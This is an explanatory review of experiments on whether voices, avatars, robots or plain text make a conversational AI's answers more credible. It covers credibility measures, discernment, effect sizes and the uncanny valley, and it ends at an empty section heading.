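# Human-like and text-based interfaces: which makes a conversational AI more credible?

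## What the studies compare and how they measure belief

A conversational agent is a computer system that answers people in ordinary language, by text or speech. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Many of these systems can give the same answer in more than one form, and researchers in psychology, communication and human–computer interaction have run experiments to test whether the form changes how much people believe the answer.

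Suppose someone asks how to stop a nosebleed. The correct answer is to sit upright, lean slightly forward and pinch the soft part of the nose for at least ten minutes. A web page can show this answer as static text, like an encyclopedia entry. A chatbot can type it out under the question. A smart speaker can read it aloud in a synthetic voice, and an on-screen avatar can speak it with a moving mouth and eyes that face the user.

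All four versions use the same words, but they differ in several other ways at once. They differ in modality, the channel that carries the message, which can be written text, sound, moving image or a combination. They also differ in how human-like (or anthropomorphic) they are, meaning how far they have features of a person, such as a voice, a face, a body, a name or the word "I". The avatar is also an embodied agent, an agent with a visible body or face, either on a screen or as a physical device such as a robot. Lastly, the versions differ in interface complexity, which is the number of channels and cues an interface presents at once and the effort of following and operating it. The avatar uses more channels than the static page and is more human-like and more complex, so a simple comparison of the two cannot show which difference mattered.

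The word "anthropomorphism" can be confusing because it has two uses. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) apply "anthropomorphic" to technology that appears human-like, which is a matter of design. In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) use "anthropomorphism" to mean people attributing human qualities to a thing. A designer can add a human feature that users hardly notice, so careful experimenters check whether users notice it. Before their main experiment, Haresamudram and colleagues had 216 people listen to short clips of four voices, ranging from a computer's built-in speech generator to a recording of a real person, and rate each on a scale from "artificial" to "lifelike".

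### Text can be human-like too

Of the four, the typed chatbot reply is hard to classify because it is text but can carry many signs of a person. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, had no voice or face, but its creator still warned of "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", as quoted in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*.

Experimenters can make a text chatbot seem more or less human by wording alone. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) describes how Araujo did this in 2018. One chatbot was named Emma and wrote informally, and people began and ended the exchange with words such as "hello" and "good bye". The other was named ChatBotX, and people typed commands such as "start" and "quit". *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) lists subtler cues, including fillers such as "Hmm", sentences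 without capital letters, dots that suggest a pause, and written-out gestures such as a nod. The way the letters appear on screen can also be a cue, and *Beyond Words* (2025) is about giving chatbots human-like typing behaviour.

Text-based and human-like interfaces are therefore seldom clearly separate. If a chatbot writes that it understands how the user feels while a smart speaker reads out a neutral paragraph, the text is arguably the more human-like of the two. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, dealt with part of the problem by presenting the same content in three ways. People read static text in the style of Wikipedia, watched a screen recording in which ChatGPT appeared to type the answer, or heard the answer from Alexa. The two text versions differ in how much they resemble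 a conversation, and the two conversational versions differ in whether the answer is written or spoken. The three versions also differed in brand, so a second experiment added versions without brand names.

Even in a carefully controlled experiment, readers can go back over a sentence, while listeners usually hear it once. This difference is unrelated to how human the voice sounds, but it may well affect whether people notice a mistake.

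### What people are asked to judge

Someone who hears the nosebleed advice can believe or doubt several things, including the advice itself. Message credibility is how accurate, authentic and believable a person judges a particular piece of information to be. The usual measure comes from Appelman and Sundar (2016), who asked people in *Measuring message credibility* how well each of those three adjectives described the content. They validated it on news. Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, used the same adjectives to compare search results on a screen with answers in Alexa's voice. Participants rated each adjective from 1 (describes it very badly) to 7 (describes it very well), and the score was the average of the three ratings.

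Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy a person judges the speaker or system to be. A well-known questionnaire by McCroskey and Teven, reproduced in *Source Credibility Measures*, has 18 pairs of opposites on seven-point scales. Six concern competence (expert or inexpert, informed or uninformed), six concern goodwill ("Cares about me" or "Doesn't care about me"), and six concern trustworthiness (honest or dishonest, phony or genuine). The instructions forbid adding the three scores together. A user could find an avatar caring but poorly informed, and a single total would hide this. The printed version asks people about their manager, and the same items are harder to answer about a loudspeaker.

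Credibility of the medium concerns the channel or device in general, apart from any one answer. After the last answer, Gaiser and Utz asked participants how "believable", "accurate", "trustworthy", "biased" and "complete" the smart speaker or search engine was. They also had participants rate the websites credited for some answers, because the "source" of a spoken answer may be the voice, the company behind it, or the site that supplied the words.

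Trust is a broader concept than credibility. In *Believing in Credibility Measures*, Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues (2023) treat trust as an attitude based on earlier experience, and credibility as a judgement made in a particular situation. Researchers also disagree about which kind of trust applies to conversational AI. Haresamudram and colleagues measured both human-type trust (competence, benevolence and integrity) and technology-type trust (functionality, helpfulness and reliability).

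Reliance means acting on a system's advice, rather than saying that one trusts it. In the example, it means leaning forward and pinching the nose. To measure reliance, an experimenter has to observe a person's choice, which may not match their rating of the system.

The questionnaires do not separate these concepts neatly. Hanimann and colleagues examined 259 credibility scales in 181 articles published between 1951 and 2018. They counted 198 different items, 123 of which appeared only once or twice. When they grouped the scales statistically by the items they used, the groups did not match the division into source, medium and message. For example, "trustworthy" is typical of source scales, yet Anderl and colleagues used it, with "accurate" and "believable", to rate individual pieces of information. When two experiments disagree about "credibility", the first thing to compare is the wording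 of the items. Only two of the 74 message scales in the review dealt with audio, so researchers who study voice assistants mostly use scales built for text.

Experiments often also measure social presence and processing fluency, which might explain a difference in belief. Social presence is the feeling of dealing with another intelligent being. Anderl and colleagues measured it with questions such as "How much did you feel you were interacting with an intelligent being". Processing fluency is how easy a message feels to take in and understand. To measure it, they asked participants whether the information was comprehensible, clear, and easy or effortful to follow.

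### Belief and discernment

A high credibility score is only welcome if the answer is right. Suppose the agent recommends tilting the head back instead, which is a common mistake because the blood then runs down the throat. A good interface would leave people believing the first answer and doubting the second. Discernment captures this:

*discernment = mean credibility of accurate information − mean credibility of inaccurate information*

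*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) uses the same subtraction for accuracy ratings of news. The following example uses invented numbers on a seven-point scale, with as many accurate answers as inaccurate ones.

| Version | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Average belief | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static text | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Synthetic voice | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 |

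Average belief is 0.4 points higher with the voice, but nearly all of the gain comes from people believing wrong answers, and discernment falls from 1.0 to 0.4. An experiment that used only accurate answers would have shown a difference of 0.1 and missed the increased belief in wrong answers. Discernment can also fall when people start to doubt accurate answers, so mean belief in accurate answers and mean belief in wrong answers are worth reading separately. Several experiments have tested whether spoken answers reduce discernment.

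The difference between the mean ratings of true and false items depends on how people use the rating scale as well as on how well they tell true from false, as Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) point out in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*. They modelled raters for whom true and false items always lie equally far apart in apparent truthfulness. The difference in means was 1.0 when the raters spread their answers over all seven points and 2.2 when they gave mostly 1s and 7s, although they could tell the items apart equally well in both cases.

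The proposed remedy comes from signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell true from false separately from a general readiness to say "true". The recommended measure is the area under a curve that plots the share of true items rated above each possible cut-off on the scale against the share of false items rated above the same cut-off. Roughly, the area is the chance that a randomly picked true item gets a higher rating than a randomly picked false one. The area hardly changed across the model's different styles of rating. This matters for interfaces because a pleasant voice might simply lead people to give more sixes and sevens. If accurate answers are already rated near the top of the scale, their ratings have little room to rise. Ratings of inaccurate answers have more room, so the gap between the two narrows even if listeners are no worse at spotting errors.

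### How the experiments are built

In a between-subjects design, each person sees or hears only one version, and the researcher compares randomly formed groups. In a within-subjects design, each person gets every version, and the researcher compares that person's responses across them. Gaiser and Utz combined the two. Each participant either read or heard six answers, so modality varied between participants, while the answers' accuracy and credited website varied within each participant.

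This mixture makes sense. Someone who reads the nosebleed advice and then hears it from a speaker will recognise it, and may guess what the experiment is about. Accuracy is easier to vary within a person because the true and false answers can concern different topics. Varying accuracy this way also removes some noise, because a rater's tendency to give high marks to everything cancels out when the researcher subtracts one of that person's ratings from another.

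Experiments also differ in whether participants join a conversation or only observe one. Participants in the experiments by Anderl and colleagues only watched or listened. Those studied by Haresamudram and colleagues watched a three-minute video of someone else planning a holiday with an assistant. Passive designs keep every word identical across versions, which is very hard to guarantee with a live language model. But they are less realistic, because participants can't interrupt or ask follow-up questions and have no personal stake in the answer.

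A single recorded answer would also show participants a less human-like chatbot than the one they use at home, because human-like behaviours often appear only later in a conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large) for 14 human-like behaviours in text, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. In simulated five-turn conversations, most of these behaviours first appeared more often in turns two to five than in turn one.

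### How large is a difference?

Researchers use different scales, so they often report a standardised difference, Cohen's *d*. For two separate groups it is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their mean:

*d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation*

Message ratings in Gaiser and Utz's experiments had a standard deviation close to 1.2. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, *d* = 0.25 means a difference of 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 points, such as between group averages of 5.3 and 5.0. The average would rise by the same amount if three in ten people gave a rating one point higher and the rest didn't change theirs.

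*Not normal* (Perugini, Calignano and Pastore, 2026) discusses two other ways to describe such a gap. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, the two groups' curves overlap by about 90 per cent at *d* = 0.25. A randomly chosen person from the higher group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the lower group about 57 per cent of the time. With no difference between the groups, this would be 50 per cent. Both figures are less reliable when ratings are lopsided, for example when they bunch near the top of the scale.

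An effect size of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these benchmarks arbitrary and notes that small effects can have large consequences. A shift of 0.3 points would be hard to notice in one user but could matter across millions of health questions, particularly if it affects belief in wrong answers.

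Values of *d* from different designs are not always comparable. In a within-subjects design, researchers may divide by the spread of people's difference scores, which is usually smaller than the spread of the ratings themselves. If both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and correlate at 0.8, the difference scores have a standard deviation of about 0.76, so a gap of 0.3 points gives a *d* of about 0.4 instead of 0.25. Averaging several answers per person before comparing groups also shrinks the spread and makes *d* larger for the same gap.

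The smaller the expected difference, the more participants an experiment needs. A two-group experiment needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.25 at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. With 50 in each group, the chance drops to roughly one in four, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the interface has no effect.

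## The view that a human-like voice or face makes a system more credible

Many designers give assistants a voice or a face because they expect people to trust them more. Syracuse University's *How Much Do We Trust Virtual Influencers?* (2025) presents a similar view of virtual influencers, computer-generated characters with a following on social media. According to the article, people find these characters more credible and authentic as they take on more human characteristics, especially if they make eye contact and show emotion. Makana Chock, a researcher quoted in the article, expects people to treat them "as social entities". The article also lists things that erode trust, such as inconsistent replies and a lack of openness about the character being virtual.

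The strongest form of the view applies even when the voice or face adds no information. Under it, the nosebleed advice should be more believable when a synthetic voice reads it out, even though the words are the same and the listener knows a machine is speaking.

### How a voice could raise belief

The argument begins with *Computers are social actors* (Nass, Steuer and Tauber, 1994), which proposed that people apply the social rules of human conversation to computers. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested politeness by having people work with a computer and then rate how well it had done. People gave kinder ratings when that computer asked for them than when a different computer did, much as they might criticize a colleague more gently to the colleague's face. People can be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings. These responses seem to be automatic, as Cohn and colleagues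 (2024) note in their summary of this research in *Believing Anthropomorphism*.

A voice should strengthen the response because, apart from machines and recordings, only people speak. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested this with a self-driving car. One version was named Iris and spoke with a recorded human voice, and people attributed more human qualities to it and trusted it more than a version without a voice. The voice raises social presence, and people who feel they are dealing with someone may give the speaker the benefit of the doubt, as they usually do in conversation.

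Sundar (2008) argued in *The MAIN Model* that the channel itself can affect credibility. He observed that people online seldom have the time or knowledge to check what they read, so they rely on heuristics, which are mental shortcuts such as "experts can be trusted". A feature of the technology can supply a cue that triggers a heuristic, which leads to a judgement about quality and so about credibility. For example, a live chat on a shop's website may make people think of good service, and they infer that the shop's information is good too. MAIN stands for the four kinds of feature in the model: modality, agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity and navigability.

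The mental shortcut that matters most for voices and faces is the realism heuristic, which Sundar summed up in an interview with Project Information Literacy as "seeing is believing". Sound and moving images resemble the world more directly than text does, so people tend to trust them more. A writer has to put an event into words and a reader has to decode them, and both steps leave room for mistakes and deception.

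The realism heuristic applies less obviously to a talking avatar than to a video of an event. Footage of a flooded street is some evidence that the street flooded, but a face reading out first-aid advice is no evidence that the advice is correct. The heuristic might still make people believe the advice more, since Sundar argues that people often use these shortcuts without noticing, but this needs testing.

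The model also includes shortcuts that could make a human-like interface less credible. Under the machine heuristic, people assume that a machine is objective and free from ideological bias, and Sundar expected a human-like appearance to weaken that assumption. He thought social presence would help mainly with social and emotional content, while a machine-like appearance would help with tasks such as selecting news. People may also dismiss a flashy interface as "all flash and no substance", which he called the bells-and-whistles heuristic. The MAIN model is therefore a useful list of possible mechanisms, but almost any experimental result would fit it. Experiments are needed to show which shortcuts people use and whether a voice makes them more likely to believe a system.

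### Adding a synthetic voice to text

Cohn and colleagues ran one of the largest of these experiments, with 2,165 US adults aged 18 to 90. Each participant clicked a button to ask 20 set questions of what looked like a language model. The answers were scripted, so everyone received the same wording. After each click, three dots appeared for a second and a half before the answer came up in a speech bubble. The questions covered health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and ranged from "Is cancer hereditary?" to "How much is a dash of salt?"

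Half of the participants only read the answers, and the other half also heard them in a synthetic female voice from Google's text-to-speech service. Within each half, some people saw answers that began with the phrase "Here's what I found" and others saw "Here's what the system found" instead, which made four groups of about 540 people.

After every answer, participants rated its accuracy on a four-point scale. They also said how risky it would be if the information were wrong and whether they would check it against other sources. At the end, they rated the system's overall trustworthiness and how human-like it seemed.

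| Rating | Effect of adding the voice | Effect of "I" instead of "the system" |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness of the system | Higher | No significant difference |
| Accuracy of the answers | Higher | Higher for medication, lower for careers |
| Risk if the answer were wrong | No significant difference | Lower for medication, higher for careers |
| Intention to check elsewhere | No significant difference | No significant difference overall |
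| Overall trustworthiness | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The voice made the system seem more human-like and its answers more accurate, as the social-response account predicts, but both effects were small. The reported statistics for human-likeness correspond to a *d* of about 0.17. For accuracy, if the two groups were coded as +1 and −1, as is usual, the statistical model implies that a typical participant would rate about 38 per cent of answers "completely accurate", the top rating, with the voice and 33 per cent without it. The gain was smaller than average for medication, where a mistaken belief could do a lot of harm.

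The published accuracy results look more certain than they should. The standard error, which measures an estimate's uncertainty, is 0.004 for the effect of the voice on accuracy ratings, compared with 0.03 and 0.04 in the matching analyses of risk and checking. Participants differed too widely in how generously they rated accuracy for a sample of this size to measure a difference between groups so precisely. A standard error of about 0.035 would be more plausible. The effect of the voice would still be statistically significant, with a test statistic of nearly 3 instead of 23, but some of the reported differences between topics would not.

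The three unchanged ratings are harder to interpret. The risk rating measured how bad people thought a wrong answer would be, and someone who fully believes an answer about medication can still think a mistake would be dangerous. The rating about checking is more informative, because if the voice had made people much more confident in the answers, they should have felt less need to look elsewhere, and they didn't. Each person rated overall trustworthiness only once but accuracy 20 times, so the experiment was better at detecting small changes in accuracy.

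The word "I" had less influence than the voice. Cohn and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped noticing an opening phrase they saw 20 times, whereas the voice continued through the whole answer. They also speculate that "I" made the detailed medication answers sound like an expert's and the career answers sound like one person's opinion. Nass and Moon noted in 2000 that computers did not then call themselves "I", which users could take as a sign that they were not dealing with a person. Chatbots now use the word constantly, so it may no longer stand out.

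Everyone who heard the voice could also read the text, so the experiment tested the effect of adding speech to a text chatbot. A smart speaker without a screen might have a different effect. Cohn and colleagues also did not vary whether the answers were correct, so their results can't show whether the extra belief was in accurate or inaccurate information.

### Why the link between human-likeness and trust is weak evidence

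Participants who saw the system as more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy. The correlation was very roughly 0.5, much stronger than any effect of the voice. Other researchers have found similar associations for robots, avatars and voice assistants, and supporters of human-like design often cite them. But the researchers in this study could randomly assign only whether participants heard a voice, not how human-like they found the system, so the association may have other explanations.

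The measures of human-likeness and trustworthiness overlap. One of the five items on the human-likeness questionnaire asked whether the system was "incompetent" or "competent". Most researchers count competence as part of trustworthiness, so the two scores would be related even if nothing else connected them. Another item ran from "fake" to "natural", and people who distrust a system might well call it fake.

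Judging a system credible could also lead people to see it as human-like. Someone who found the 20 answers sensible might conclude that the system was trustworthy and then describe it as lifelike, because a knowledgeable person would give sensible answers. General attitudes could produce the same pattern, since people who are enthusiastic about AI, or who like to give high marks, will tend to score a system highly on every scale. This is more likely because participants filled in both measures at the end of the session, one straight after the other.

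The random assignment of the voice allows a partial check of whether seeing a system as human-like makes people trust it. If it does, a voice that raises human-likeness should also raise trust. If the whole association were causal, a rise of 0.17 standard deviations in human-likeness would increase trust by about half as much, or 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations. Even with more than a thousand people in each group, an experiment would detect such a small difference only about half the time. The lack of a detected effect on trustworthiness is therefore compatible with a causal link but does not support one. A stronger test would need a feature that changes human-likeness greatly and a questionnaire that leaves out competence.

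### Spoken and written recommendations

Marketing researchers have reached the same prediction from media richness theory, which Daft and Lengel introduced in 1986. According to this theory, a channel works better if it carries more cues, because tone, pace and emphasis help prevent misunderstandings. In *Effects of voice assistant recommendations on consumer behavior*, Flavián, Akdim and Casaló (2023) used the theory to predict that people would find spoken recommendations more credible than written ones.

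The first experiment, in November 2021, had 130 participants who had all used a voice assistant before. They imagined that they needed a suitcase for a trip to meet their partner's parents, or a restaurant for an anniversary dinner. Some read a recommendation written as an online customer review, while others played a recording of a synthetic female voice that stood in for Alexa. Both groups then rated how fair, accurate, credible and convincing the recommendation was.

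The spoken recommendation scored higher on credibility, with a standardised coefficient of 0.26 in a model that also included the type of product. The simple correlation between hearing the recommendation and finding it credible was weaker, at 0.17 (equivalent to a *d* of about 0.34). With 130 people, that correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Flavián and colleagues also reported that the voice increased people's intentions to follow the recommendation and to buy the product. They inferred this indirectly, because people who heard the voice gave higher credibility ratings and people who gave higher ratings had stronger intentions. But hearing the recommendation rather than reading it had a correlation of only 0.07 with the intention to follow it, 0.02 with the intention to buy, and −0.05 with the intention to recommend the product to others. An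 indirect effect can exist even when the overall difference is nearly zero, and the overall difference is what matters to someone deciding whether to add a voice.

The second experiment, in July 2022, gave a clearer result. Flavián and colleagues asked 401 people to choose between following the recommendation, looking for more recommendations and keeping an imaginary $85. The odds of following it were about 1.6 times as high after the spoken version. For a restaurant recommended by a woman, their model implies that the chance of following the recommendation rose from about 14 per cent to 20 per cent. People were also slightly more likely to follow recommendations from a male voice or a reviewer with a male name than from a female one, although the evidence for this was weaker.

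In both experiments, the effect of the voice is hard to isolate because the written recommendation came from a customer and the spoken one came from a voice assistant. People might prefer Alexa because they suspect that online reviews are fake, or because they assume that the assistant chose the product to suit them. On the other hand, Alexa read out a satisfied customer's story, which began "Last week I went to Summer House restaurant". A voice assistant can't go to a restaurant, so a more suitable script might have made the spoken version more believable. A written recommendation from Alexa would have been a better comparison.

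### From early avatars to celebrity faces

In *The Effects of Text-To-Speech Voice and 3D Avatars on Consumer Trust*, Qiu and Benbasat (2004) had 72 people, mostly students, shop for a digital camera on a simulated website. Participants could ask questions of a customer service representative, a trained assistant typing in another room. They received the answers as text, as speech in a synthetic AT&T voice, or as both. Half also saw a three-dimensional avatar that waved or nodded when the answer contained certain words, such as "Hello".

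The avatar made almost no difference. Trust in the representative's competence averaged 5.58 out of 7 with it and 5.46 without it. Qiu and Benbasat blamed the technology of the time, since the avatar had no facial expressions and its movements did not quite match the voice.

Their results for voice were more favourable but odd. Average trust in competence was 5.26 with text, 5.93 with voice and 5.38 with both. The differences narrowly missed statistical significance, and each average came from only 24 people. If the differences are real, voice helped when it replaced text but did very little when it was added to text, although two decades later Cohn and colleagues found a small benefit from combining the two. The participants were also judging a person who spoke through a synthetic voice, so the experiment tests trust in machines only indirectly.

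In *How social is social responses to computers?*, Gong (2008) showed 168 participants computer characters that ranged from barely human images to pictures of real people. Participants placed more trust in characters with more human-like faces. This is good evidence that appearance can affect trust, but the study didn't compare the characters with a plain-text version.

In *Evaluating Anthropomorphic Product Recommendation Agents* (2009), Qiu and Benbasat found that a humanoid body and a human voice increased the social presence users felt with software that recommends products. Users who felt more social presence also trusted the software more and had a stronger intention to use it. Each step matches the social-response account. However, the second finding is only a correlation, like the link between human-likeness and trust, because the researchers could not control how much social presence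 each person felt.

Modern faces are far more realistic than any of these. *Less Artificial, More Intelligent* (Seymour, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on digital humans, avatars designed to look and behave like real people. In one, participants used a commercial digital human and a chatbot, and most found the digital human uncanny, robotic or hard to talk to. Overall, current digital humans attracted more affinity than chatbots but were otherwise similar. So people can warm to a face without trusting it more, which is a problem for the view that warmth leads to trust.

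Seymour and colleagues then tested what a better system might achieve by telling participants that AI controlled a digital human that a person was in fact operating. Participants still preferred a human agent on a video call, but the researchers found no evidence of a difference once they controlled for visual quality. This suggests that the problems with existing digital humans may disappear as the technology improves. These experiments compared the digital human with a human on video, so they do not show that a perfect digital human would be more credible than text.

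The strongest recent evidence that a face alone can raise trust comes from research on celebrity avatars. *Celebrity-as-a-Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied "digital twins", which are avatars that copy a particular person's identity. In two experiments, people saw a customer service agent as more capable, benevolent and trustworthy when it looked like a celebrity, whether a person or an AI controlled it. A celebrity's face is no guide to how well the agent can answer a question, so the higher ratings of ability are a clear case of appearance affecting perceived expertise.

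An earlier conference paper on the same subject, *Celebrity at Your Service* (2023), describes an experiment in which researchers used a neural network to generate a digital version of the actor Hugh Jackman. People who saw the agent as more of a celebrity also rated its ability, benevolence and integrity more highly. When participants thought that AI controlled the agent, they saw it as less benevolent but were more willing to use the service.

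A famous face may affect credibility differently from human-likeness in general. *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase* (Qi, Wang and Tang, 2026) compared digital twins of celebrities and experts with realistic digital humans not modelled on anyone in particular. Celebrity twins made product recommendations more effective mainly through emotional trust, a feeling of security about relying on the agent. Expert twins also increased cognitive trust, a more reasoned judgement that the agent is competent. A company could therefore benefit from using a famous or expert face in ways it would not from using an equally lifelike stranger's.

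An experiment in virtual reality tested the face and the voice separately. In *What Makes a Virtual Celebrity Agent Trustworthy in VR* (2026), 30 people met several versions of Sheldon Cooper, a character from the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*. The character's visual style affected how much they trusted it. Using a clone of the actor's voice instead of an ordinary synthetic one affected only how realistic and familiar the character seemed. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the voice on trust, but a more realistic voice did not have a large one.

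In the celebrity experiments, Yuan and colleagues also found that people reacted less negatively to an agent's errors when it looked like a celebrity, and the 2023 experiment had the same result. This benefits companies because customers keep using the service, but it could harm people who need correct information, since a user who readily forgives an error may also be slow to doubt the next answer. However, the researchers measured reactions to the agent, not whether people believed its incorrect answers. The team's project page, Indiana University's *Celebrity Digital Humans in Customer Service*, lists the manipulation of users among the ethical concerns that the work raised.

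## The view that plain text is believed more

A voice or face might also make people believe an answer less. People who hold this view point out that readers can reread an answer and compare its parts, while listeners have to remember it, which takes more effort. Text answers also resemble the sources people already consult, such as encyclopedias, medical websites and search results. And a machine that imitates a person imperfectly may seem false or unsettling, which could make people doubt what it tells them.

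These reasons lead to different predictions. If rereading or familiarity matters most, people should believe text more than a smart speaker, a robot or an avatar. If imperfect imitation matters most, people might believe a voice alone nearly as much as text, and credibility should drop when a face or body is added. Rereading also helps people find mistakes, so it should increase belief in an answer only if they find none. The advantage of familiarity could fade as people get used to talking to machines.

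### One language model behind three interfaces

In *Trust by Interface*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the view directly. They connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to a chat page, an Amazon Echo Dot smart speaker and a home-made robot with a speaker inside. Each participant used all three, in varying order, to look up three health questions each time. The nine questions covered general information, symptoms and causes, and treatments. One was "How can I lower my heart rate?" Participants could ask follow-up questions, so they had real conversations instead of watching recordings.

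After each search, participants rated their trust in the information on an 11-item questionnaire. The chat page scored highest, but the differences were mostly small. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the interfaces made no difference. The last column, calculated from the reported statistics for 16 people, divides each gap by the spread of people's difference scores.

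| Comparison | p-value | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat page and robot | .024 | 0.63 |
| Smart speaker and robot | .122 | 0.41 |
| Chat page and smart speaker | .628 | 0.12 |

Only the difference between the chat page and the robot passes the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the tests don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract of "higher trust levels in information delivered via text-based interface compared to others". Even the difference with the robot is uncertain, because making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. A common correction for this lowers the threshold to about 1.7 per cent, and the robot comparison's p-value of .024 (2.4 per cent) does not meet it.

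The results for text and speech were close, but the sample was too small to show that the two are equal. The data are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 0.4 for the speaker to nearly 0.7 for the chat page.

The number of participants is unclear. The methods section gives 16, and the p-values fit that number, but the paper reports some correlations for 20 people and attributes some interview comments to a participant labelled P20. The project page (*Trust perception in multimodal user interfaces*, 2023) and a longer journal article (*Interface Matters*, 2025) both give 20. The journal article reports that trust varied significantly across the interfaces, but the robot alone could account for that result.

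The robot was also a poor example of an embodied agent. It did not move, and it spoke in the same female voice as the Echo Dot, which Sun and colleagues admit may not have suited its appearance. People's low trust in it is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a polished avatar.

The questionnaire and the format of the answers both gave text an advantage. The trust score combined credibility and usefulness with readability, and a spoken answer may score lower on readability without seeming less true. GPT-4 also tended to answer in numbered lists, which suit a screen. Several participants found them tiring to listen to and would have preferred a short summary first or something more like a story.

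### What the participants said

In interviews afterwards, most participants said they trusted the chat page most, with the speaker close behind and the robot well below. The most common reason was habit. "I think we are used a lot to this text thing," one participant said. Participants were used to looking up health questions on Google or professional websites, and the chat page reminded some of them of WhatsApp.

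Others talked about keeping track of the answer. One liked text because "I can see everything and I know exactly what I want to ask". Another said it was easy to do other things while listening, and a third pointed out that text can be shared with friends or a doctor. Some would happily use voice for everyday questions but wanted text for serious ones. Four said they would trust the information more if the system gave its sources.

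Most of these sensible reasons favour text over speech, but the trust ratings for those two interfaces hardly differed. The participants had just used three interfaces in a row and knew that the researchers wanted a comparison, so they may have been explaining a general preference. People can prefer a format because it is convenient without finding its contents more believable. For example, in *'More like a person than reading text in a machine'* (Olafsson, Parmar and colleagues, 2021), people could choose between an embodied agent and a conventional screen. They chose the screen more often for transactions and when time was short, which may have had nothing to do with belief.

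The robot's low score may also have had more to do with its usability than its body. Participants who found the robot easier to use trusted its information more, with a correlation of 0.66. Like the link between human-likeness and trust, this is only an association, but it offers a simpler explanation than distrust of an artificial person.

### Taking the face away

If a face reduces an agent's credibility, a voice-only agent should be more credible than one with both a face and a voice. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked ten people with psychological training to play a distressed first-year student. Each talked to four versions of a supportive agent for five to seven minutes. Two versions were voice-only, and the other two had a virtual human made by Soul Machines.

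Average trust was 7.5 out of 10 for voice alone and 7.05 with the virtual human. Participants also rated the voice-only agents higher for dealing with their concerns, at 8.15 compared with 7.2. Wen and colleagues did not test whether these differences were larger than chance would produce. The gap in trust adds up to only nine points across 20 pairs of ratings, so one person with strong feelings about faces could have caused it. The voices may also have mattered, because one of the voice-only agents ran on ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, while both agents with a face ran on Soul Machines.

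The interviews suggest why a face might help some people and hinder others. One participant valued "a friendly face that makes it easier to talk", while another was upset when the virtual human showed a negative expression. Several felt less pressure with only a voice, and one said it let them picture someone they trusted. But these comments are about trusting someone enough to confide in them, and a person might find a voice comforting without believing its medical advice. The experiment also had no text version, so it can support only the claim that faces are a disadvantage.

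A hospital study provides some evidence about text, but the text was combined with a face and voice. For *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025) built a nurse avatar that answered questions using GPT-4o and a Dutch hospital's brochures. They showed two videos, each just over a minute long, to 165 adults over 40. In the videos, the avatar spoke its answers to questions about hip surgery and delirium after an operation, and the words appeared at the bottom of the screen.

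Participants then rated how much five features contributed to their trust, from 0 to 6. The on-screen text scored highest (4.4), followed by the hospital setting (4.0), the use of the brochures (3.9), the hospital logo (3.5) and the nurse's uniform (3.4). People apparently valued being able to read the answer more than the avatar's professional appearance.

However, every participant saw all five features, and people are often poor judges of what influenced them. Boumans and colleagues suggest that the text may have helped because the sound was sometimes unclear, in which case the text would matter less with better audio. Testing one version without the text and another without the avatar would show how much the text adds and whether people need the nurse at all.

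### The uncanny valley

The claim that imperfect imitation causes distrust usually rests on the uncanny valley, an idea the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Mori suggested that people warm to a robot as it becomes more human-like, until it looks almost human and they find it eerie. The eeriness fades only when they can hardly tell the robot from a real person. The "valley" is the dip in a graph of people's affinity for the robot against its human-likeness.

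One well-supported explanation for the unease is perceptual mismatch, where some features look more human than others, as when a realistic face has artificial eyes. Another is that a human appearance leads people to expect human behaviour, and the machine then disappoints them.

*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025), a systematic review of the uncanny valley's effect on trust, reports mixed evidence that the valley exists. Eeriness alone does not prove the theory, because a corpse or a horror-film monster is eerie for other reasons. A proper test needs at least three levels of human-likeness, and preferably five or more, with separate ratings of how human and how eerie each one seems. Many experiments compare only two characters, which is too few to reveal a dip.

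Plain text avoids the uncanny valley because it has no face that could look unconvincing. A cartoon also avoids it, and in theory a perfect digital human would too. The uncanny valley is therefore a reason to avoid unconvincing faces, but it doesn't justify preferring text to every human-like design.

### Mismatched faces and voices

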